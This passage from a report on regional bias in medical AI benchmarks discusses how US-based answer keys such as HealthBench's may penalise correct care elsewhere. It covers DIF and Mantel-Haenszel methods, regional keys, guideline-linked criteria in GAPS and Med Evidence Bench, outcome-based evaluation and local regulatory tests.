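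GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, had a rho of 0.54 with clinical performance, about the same as India's MedMCQA. A model that is good at mathematics is usually good at many other things, so much of MedQA's predictive value may come from general ability. That would help an American benchmark rank models in other countries even if some of its answers are wrong there, and it would fit the fairly stable rankings in *JHealthBench-L*.

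*Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (2025) examined individual questions rather than rankings. It measured how often a model handles a real case correctly when it has answered a similar MedQA question correctly. This rate was little higher than the model's overall accuracy on real cases, so a correct exam answer barely helped predict whether the model would handle a similar patient correctly. The paper suggests that cluttered clinical notes, which doctors in every country have to deal with, may be one reason.

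Kim and Yoon grouped their results by task, data source and type of evaluation, but not by country, so the 0.59 can't show whether an American examination predicts performance less well in Seoul or Lima than in Boston. Their data are public, so another team could sort the 168 studies by country and calculate rho for each region that has enough of them.

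## Ways to test for regional bias and reduce it

### Asking every clinician about every item

In a crossed study, clinicians from several health systems all judge the same items. The American and British heart panels of the 1980s worked this way, because both rated the same list of patients. For an AI benchmark, each clinician would read a case, a model's reply and one criterion, and decide whether the reply deserves the points. Researchers can then divide each judgement into parts:

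$$y_{ijc}=\mu+I_i+C_c+(IC)_{ic}+P_{j(c)}+e_{ijc}$$

Here $y_{ijc}$ is the judgement of clinician $j$ from country $c$ on item $i$, and $\mu$ is the overall average. The table explains the other terms.

| Part | What a large value would mean | What the benchmark's builders could do |
|---|---|---|
| $I_i$, item | Some replies meet their criteria better than others in every country | Nothing, because the benchmark should measure this |
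| $C_c$, country | One country's clinicians are stricter about everything | Publish scores under each country's standard |
| $(IC)_{ic}$, item by country | Countries disagree about particular items | Find those items and give them regional answers |
| $P_{j(c)}$, clinician | Individuals within a country differ in strictness | Use more reviewers for each item |
| $e_{ijc}$, remainder | Clinicians read an item differently or inconsistently | Reword unclear criteria and ask some clinicians twice |

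Generalizability theory shows that a panel from a single country cannot measure item-by-country variance. Each country has to supply at least two clinicians, because one doctor's personal habits would look like national ones. The specialties should also match across countries, since heart surgeons and cardiologists on the European panel differed more consistently than clinicians of different nationalities did.

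The instructions given to doctors also affect how much they agree. Doctors who each imagine a patient in their own country will disagree about the emergency number, but they will probably agree if they are all told that the patient is in Osaka. Any remaining disagreement would show how well doctors can judge care in a system where they don't work. An international panel depends on that ability, so it would be worth running the study both with and without a stated location.

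If four clinicians from each of five countries judged a sample of 100 cases with 11 criteria each, they would make 22,000 judgements, which would take about 370 hours at a minute each. Covering all 48,562 HealthBench criteria this way would require nearly a million judgements. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* describes a one-country version of this design, in which three senior Chinese physicians judged the same 1,296 criteria for its benchmark, Med Evidence Bench. Three physicians from another country could judge them too, though they would need to read Chinese or use a translation.

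A study with four clinicians per country can estimate how much of a benchmark depends on country, but it can't reliably identify the items responsible. For example, all four clinicians from country A might accept a criterion that only one of four from country B accepts. Even if country made no difference, five acceptances among eight clinicians would split at least that unevenly about 14% of the time.

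### Finding the items that divide two groups

Examination boards look for biased items with differential item functioning (DIF) analysis, which tests whether people of equal overall ability but from different groups answer an item differently. *Differential Item Functioning Among English Language Learners on a Large-Scale Mathematics Assessment* explains that analysts first match people on ability, for example by total score, and then compare the groups. Without matching, an ordinary difference in knowledge between the groups could be mistaken for a fault in the item.

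Suppose 50 clinicians from country A and 50 from country B answer a benchmark item, and all of them agree with the answer key on about 80% of the other items. On this item, 45 clinicians from country A give the keyed answer, and 20 from country B do. The odds of agreeing with the key are 45 to 5, or 9, in country A and 20 to 30, or about 0.67, in country B. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 13.5. A ratio of 1 would mean that country made no difference.

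The Mantel-Haenszel method makes this comparison at every score level and pools the results. At level $k$, let $a_k$ and $b_k$ be the numbers of clinicians from country A who agree and disagree with the key, $c_k$ and $d_k$ the same numbers for country B, and $n_k$ the total. The pooled odds ratio is

$$\alpha_{MH}=\frac{\sum_k a_k d_k/n_k}{\sum_k b_k c_k/n_k}.$$

The middle row of the table is the example above, and the other two rows are also invented.

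| Score on the other items | Country A: agree / disagree | Country B: agree / disagree | Odds ratio | $ad/n$ | $bc/n$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 14 / 6 | 10 / 30 | 7.0 | 7.00 | 1.00 |
| Middle | 45 / 5 | 20 / 30 | 13.5 | 13.50 | 1.00 |
| High | 38 / 2 | 12 / 8 | 12.7 | 5.07 | 0.40 |
| **Pooled** | | | **10.7** | 25.57 | 2.40 |

Combining all the clinicians without matching them would give 12.1, which is too high because more of country A's clinicians are in the top group.

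Analysts often convert the odds ratio to the "delta" scale by multiplying its natural logarithm by 2.35. *Validity of a single-item indicator of treatment side effect bother*, which compared cancer patients' answers between countries at five score levels, treats delta values below 1 as negligible and values of 1.5 or more as large. The invented item has a delta of 5.6. An odds ratio of 1.9 is enough to count as large.

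Testing 1,000 items at the usual 5% significance threshold would flag about 50 by chance. *Measurement properties of the musculoskeletal health questionnaire (MSK-HQ)*, another comparison between countries, corrected for the number of tests. It also used item purification, in which analysts remove flagged items from the matching score and rerun the analysis.

Purification is especially important for a benchmark, because the matching score is calculated from the same answer key that may be biased. If many items follow country A's practice, country B's doctors lose points for good care, and the analysis matches them with weaker doctors from country A. If the key lowered their scores by the same amount on every item, the analysis might not flag any items. It would be safer to match doctors on items whose answers shouldn't vary by country, such as questions about how a drug works.

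Medical examiners already use differential item functioning (DIF) to compare doctors trained in different countries. In *Implementing statistical equating for MRCP(UK) parts 1 and 2*, McManus, Chis and colleagues (2014) studied a British examination for physicians that calibrates its questions on UK graduates and applies the same pass mark to everyone. Pass rates among non-UK graduates seemed to rise after the examiners adopted this method, but the rise was not associated with any change in DIF. Some of the non-UK graduates were already training in Britain. A benchmark study should therefore group doctors by where they practise, because two doctors from the same medical school may now follow different guidelines.

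### What a flagged item means

A flagged item still needs clinical review, because the answer key may be right. In the invented example, country B's guideline may recommend a different treatment, which would suggest bias in the key. But country B's doctors may be following a rule that their guideline has dropped, or a poor translation may have misled them. A doctor who knows country B's current guideline could tell the first two explanations apart, and a bilingual reviewer could check the translation.

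School test questions are often flagged for differential item functioning (DIF) for harmless reasons. *Finding Words Associated with DIF* (2025) used language models to predict DIF from the text of 42,180 English and mathematics questions. Many of the words associated with DIF came from small topics that the test designers had included on purpose. Similarly, a malaria question might be flagged because one country's doctors see far more malaria, and deleting it would make the benchmark worse.

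Language models could take the test instead of clinicians, at much lower cost. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) analysed AI benchmarks this way, comparing other languages with English. On average, it flagged 48.3% of items in MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems, and 31.8% in MMLU, a general knowledge test. Among flagged items, the chance of a correct answer shifted by roughly 38 percentage points.

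Arithmetic problems have the same answers in every country, so the MGSM flags probably come from translation or from models' weaker command of some languages. The same test on a medical benchmark couldn't separate those effects from bias in the answer key. It could also miss bias in the key, because models that default to American practice would match an American key in every language.

### Eight remedies compared

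| Remedy | What it fixes | Main cost | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report where reviewers practise | Readers can't tell whose habits may be in the key | Almost none | The key stays the same |
| State the country in the prompt | Some questions have no single answer | A small edit to each case | The key must fit the country named |
| Tag region-dependent items | Averages mix shared and local medicine | Review by people who know several systems | How well a model knows other countries' rules |
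| Write a separate key for each region | False penalties | Grows with every country added | Whether each local key is right |
| Accept several answers | False penalties | Small | Credit for answers that are wrong for the patient |
| Tie criteria to dated guidelines | Criteria have no visible basis | A library that someone must keep current | Which country's guideline to use, and topics without one |
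| Localise cases and criteria | Both the cases and the answers are foreign | About an hour of physician time per case in Japan | Assumptions that local reviewers share |
| Recruit a panel from many countries | One country's doctors share assumptions | Recruitment, translation and many more judgements | How to settle disagreements |

### Labelling reviewers, patients and items

Reporting where reviewers practise takes almost no effort, and existing standards could encourage it. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) presents 29 recommendations from an international project called STANDING Together. They cover data used to build or evaluate medical AI, and call for transparency about a dataset's contents and limitations. Being written in one country is a limitation of an answer key, so its builders should declare it.

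As with HealthBench, the project's count of countries needs explaining. People from 58 countries contributed, but the 194 people who voted on the recommendations came from 25 countries. Benchmark developers should report how many criteria the doctors in each country wrote. *Dataset documentation for responsible AI* lists the way people label data and a lack of diversity in the study team among the sources of bias, and both can bias an answer key.

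The other standard, TRIPOD-LLM, is a reporting checklist for studies of language models in health care. Med Evidence Bench follows it, and its paper gives the workplaces of the clinicians who built the benchmark. Many studies meet the checklist only in part. *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology* applied it to kidney research and found that few studies addressed fairness, bias or the setting in which people would use the model. The MedCheck checklist, from Chen and colleagues, includes a question about whether qualified medical experts took part. It could also help if they extended that question to cover where those experts practise.

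The reviewers' location can still mislead readers. A team from a Beijing hospital and the Chinese company Ant Group built *GAPS*, but took its answers from an American lung cancer guideline. A reader who knew only where the team worked would expect the answers to follow Chinese practice. Benchmark developers therefore need to report the sources of their answers as well as their reviewers' location.

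Stating the patient's country in the prompt gives a region-dependent question a definite answer, but this helps only if someone also checks that the answer key is correct for that country. Models sometimes fail to follow the instruction, and those replies should lose points. In Epstein's Australian test, for example, eight models gave a foreign antibiotic dose. A benchmark should still include some cases that don't state a country, because real users often leave it out and a good reply may need to ask for it.

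Tags that mark which items depend on region let readers separate local rules from shared medicine without a new answer key. In the earlier invented example, models U and V scored 90% and 88% on the shared items but differed greatly on the 20% that depended on region. With tags, a hospital in country B could see that the two models were nearly equal on the shared items and then test the local items itself. The tags are reliable only if the people who assign them know several health systems.

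### Changing the answers

Accepting every country's answer removes false penalties but can also hide which country's practice a model follows by default. Models U and V always gave either country A's answer or country B's on the region-dependent items, so both would get full marks on those items. Overall, U would score 92.0% and V 90.4%. Based on these scores, a hospital in country B would choose U, although V scores higher under country B's own key.

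In *Beyond the Rubric*, Dey and colleagues propose a more careful version that keeps HealthBench as a common base and adds "region-aware, date-stamped, property-based checks". For the question about the cost of an IUD, such a check might test whether the reply gives a correct current price for the user's country and mentions any free public service. The same criterion would work in Mumbai and Chicago. But the grader would need a reliable, dated list of prices and services for each country, so much of the work would move from writing criteria to maintaining those lists.

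A separate answer key for each region avoids giving credit for another country's answer. At the Japanese team's rate of an hour per case, rewriting all 5,000 HealthBench cases would take 5,000 physician hours for each country. Tagging the region-dependent criteria first would reduce this time, because physicians would need to rewrite only those criteria.

Developers can keep the conversations the same and mark one set of replies against several regional answer keys to see how much of a score depends on the key. Full localisation also replaces cases that make little sense locally, such as questions about billing US Medicare, so the original and localised scores are harder to compare.

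### Criteria tied to dated guidelines

*GAPS* starts from a single document, version 3.2025 of the lung cancer guideline from the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, an alliance of American cancer centres. A program collects the studies that the guideline cites, follows their citations for two more layers, then freezes the collection. For each question, it defines the patients, treatment, alternative and outcome, and searches guidelines first, then systematic reviews, then trials. It turns what it finds into criteria for a good answer and a list of mistakes graded by severity.

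The first release has 92 questions and 1,691 criteria. The automated pipeline agreed with five senior clinical experts 90% of the time, with a kappa of 0.77. This agreement supports the scoring, but it doesn't show whether an American recommendation suits a patient in Beijing. The team says the method works with any guideline, so others could build a Chinese or British answer key, though the published test uses only the American one.

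Med Evidence Bench is more explicit about region. For each medical claim, its team recorded the source's issuing body, year, version, exact passage, patient group, threshold and region. A program compared each criterion with the case and marked it as verified, lacking evidence or mismatched, and physicians reviewed the result. A mismatch could involve the patient's age, the laboratory's units or the country. When guidelines from different regions covered the same point, the team compared their patient groups and recommendations, and independent experts resolved anything still unclear.

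The library of about 40,000 documents is mostly Chinese, which suits a benchmark built from Chinese patients' records. But some criteria require a reply to name its source, usually a Chinese guideline, although the prompt asks only for an interpretation of the case. Models averaged 0.165 on this group of criteria, compared with 0.366 on criteria about applying the evidence. The team acknowledges that replies based on equivalent international guidance may not have received credit. Linking criteria to documents made the answer key easier to check, but requiring models to name those documents introduced a new requirement to cite mostly Chinese sources.

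Regional mistakes in either benchmark's list of serious errors also have an outsized effect, because a single critical error in *GAPS* or listed safety error in Med Evidence Bench sets the score for the whole question to zero. If an answer key built from Japanese guidance listed the American dose of the stroke drug t-PA as an overdose, a reply that was right for a patient in Boston would score zero. Reviewers should check the region-dependent items on these lists first.

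Recording guideline dates and versions should make updates easier, because a team can find every criterion that relies on a replaced guideline. The Med Evidence Bench team has not yet tried this across successive versions. An automatic check should also look for newer guidelines on the same subject. The check that missed the outdated Australian answer did not do this.

### Disputes about who should set the standard

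A panel from many countries may drop the items its members disagree about. Suppose half the members come from country A and half from country B, and the panel keeps only the criteria that three-quarters of members accept. The panel would drop every item on which the two countries split. Models U and V would then score 90% and 88%, and the benchmark would no longer test local rules, the area where models did worst in Australia.

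Averaging can produce an answer that no country uses. The American, British and Dutch treatment lines for paracetamol poisoning are 150, 100 and 75 mg/L, and their mean is 108. A British patient at 105 mg/L should get the antidote, but an answer key based on the mean would mark that as a mistake. Medians can also hide disagreement. If five doctors rate an action 9 on a nine-point scale and five rate it 1, the median is 5. Wu and colleagues' NOHARM scoring would then treat the action as harmless whether or not it is taken, although both groups of doctors think the choice matters a great deal.

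These problems arise when the panel has to produce a single answer. The panel could instead publish each country's ratings and use the disagreements to decide which items need separate answer keys for each region. Every item would then need several reviewers from each country. HealthBench's criterion on American IUD costs shows that recruiting reviewers widely is not enough.

A local panel can turn poor local care, such as the inappropriate heart procedures in England's Trent region, into a standard. Reviewers could require a stated reason for each local exception, such as a law, an unavailable drug, a difference in how common a disease is or a published guideline. A doctor from another country could then challenge the reason. This would catch some outdated habits, but the outside doctor may also reject a sensible adaptation to scarce equipment.

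Guidelines can settle some of these arguments, but only where they exist. *GAPS* excludes cases that its documents don't support, and Med Evidence Bench admits a medical claim only if the team can link it to a source. A country with few guidelines would get a short benchmark or one based on foreign guidelines. Med Evidence Bench partly avoids this by accepting textbooks and hospitals' own validated procedures as its lowest tier of evidence. In a poorer country, local procedures may better reflect what clinics can do than foreign guidelines, though they may have less research behind them.

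Kaul and Khurshid describe a case in which following guidelines led to worse advice. An 87-year-old woman with heart failure had swollen ankles, a side effect of the drug diltiazem. Her doctor stopped the diltiazem and reduced the furosemide she was taking for the swelling, and she improved. OpenEvidence, an AI service designed to cite guidelines and similar documents, recommended more furosemide. A benchmark with an answer key based on the same guidelines might have scored that advice as correct in every country.

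### Patient outcomes as the standard

Kaul and Khurshid propose basing medical AI evaluation more on patient outcomes and less on guidelines or clinicians' opinions. A benchmark could test how well a model predicts the results of completed randomised trials. Where no trial exists, researchers could estimate a treatment's effect from medical records kept out of the model's training.

Benchmarks that use real outcomes are rare. Kaul and Khurshid started from a review of 4,609 clinical evaluations of language models, of which 789 nominally involved treatment. About 89% of these relied on guidelines or human opinion. Only 16 were reusable benchmarks about treatment that used real outcomes.

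Patient outcomes could be most useful for setting benchmark answers where countries disagree about what works. If early MRI leads to better recovery from stroke than early CT in comparable hospitals, that is a better reason to prefer it than a vote among radiologists. But the best choice may differ between a hospital that can provide an MRI scan in ten minutes and one that needs two hours. Basing the answer key on a trial from one country can therefore introduce that country's regional assumptions.

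Kaul and Khurshid accept that trials can be too small, lose patients or recruit people unlike those in ordinary care. They argue that a model can use these features to predict a trial's result, so researchers can separate the effect of the design from that of the treatment. This works only if there are enough trials to learn from, and it can't supply evidence from countries where nobody has run a trial.

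Another objection is that hospitals need AI that follows guidelines. Kaul and Khurshid reply that medical evidence is full of controversy and that AI should help resolve it. Resolving controversy is a reasonable aim for research, but a doctor who may have to defend a decision under French malpractice law still needs to know the French standard.

Some regional items have no outcome to measure. A trial can't determine Japan's ambulance number or who may prescribe a drug. Outcome data alone can't determine where to set the paracetamol treatment line, because someone has to weigh liver damage against the treatment's side effects. Kaul and Khurshid themselves leave empathy, social norms and ethics to human judgement. They also want the change to be gradual, because medical records are often fragmented and hard to obtain.

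### A common benchmark or local tests

Dey and colleagues want to keep one global benchmark, with regional checks, so that scores stay comparable between models. Epstein instead wants to determine whether a model is fit for use in Australia, and proposes that regulators treat the model as an ingredient of a medical product. Australia already limits some medicines to a list of permitted ingredients. Similarly, a product could include only models that reached a minimum accuracy on local rules and stayed below a maximum rate of confident errors.

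The two proposals are compatible. A developer comparing fifty models needs shared questions, but a score averaged over questions based on Australian and American rules is of little use to an Australian regulator. A regulator could use the common benchmark to rule out weak models and then require a local test.

A legal standard based on Epstein's test would need independent clinicians to review the answers, because one doctor wrote them all. An organization would have to keep most questions secret and retest models as rules change. Regulators would have to set the pass mark before seeing any scores, whereas Epstein raised the test's pass mark from 90% to 95% after seeing early results. Epstein discloses directing a consultancy that could profit from advising on clinical AI.

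Even then, passing would be weak evidence of how the finished product performs. Supplying the relevant rule changed one model's score by as much as 36 percentage points, so a weaker model with a good guideline library could be safer than a better model without one. Epstein therefore wants tests of the whole product alongside the model standard.

Local tests also have to be large. Epstein estimates that showing the best model falls short of 95% would take about 350 questions, instead of the 137 scored, if the model's score stayed the same. Each country that adopted such a standard would need a similar number of questions, reviewed by its own clinicians and rewritten whenever the rules changed.
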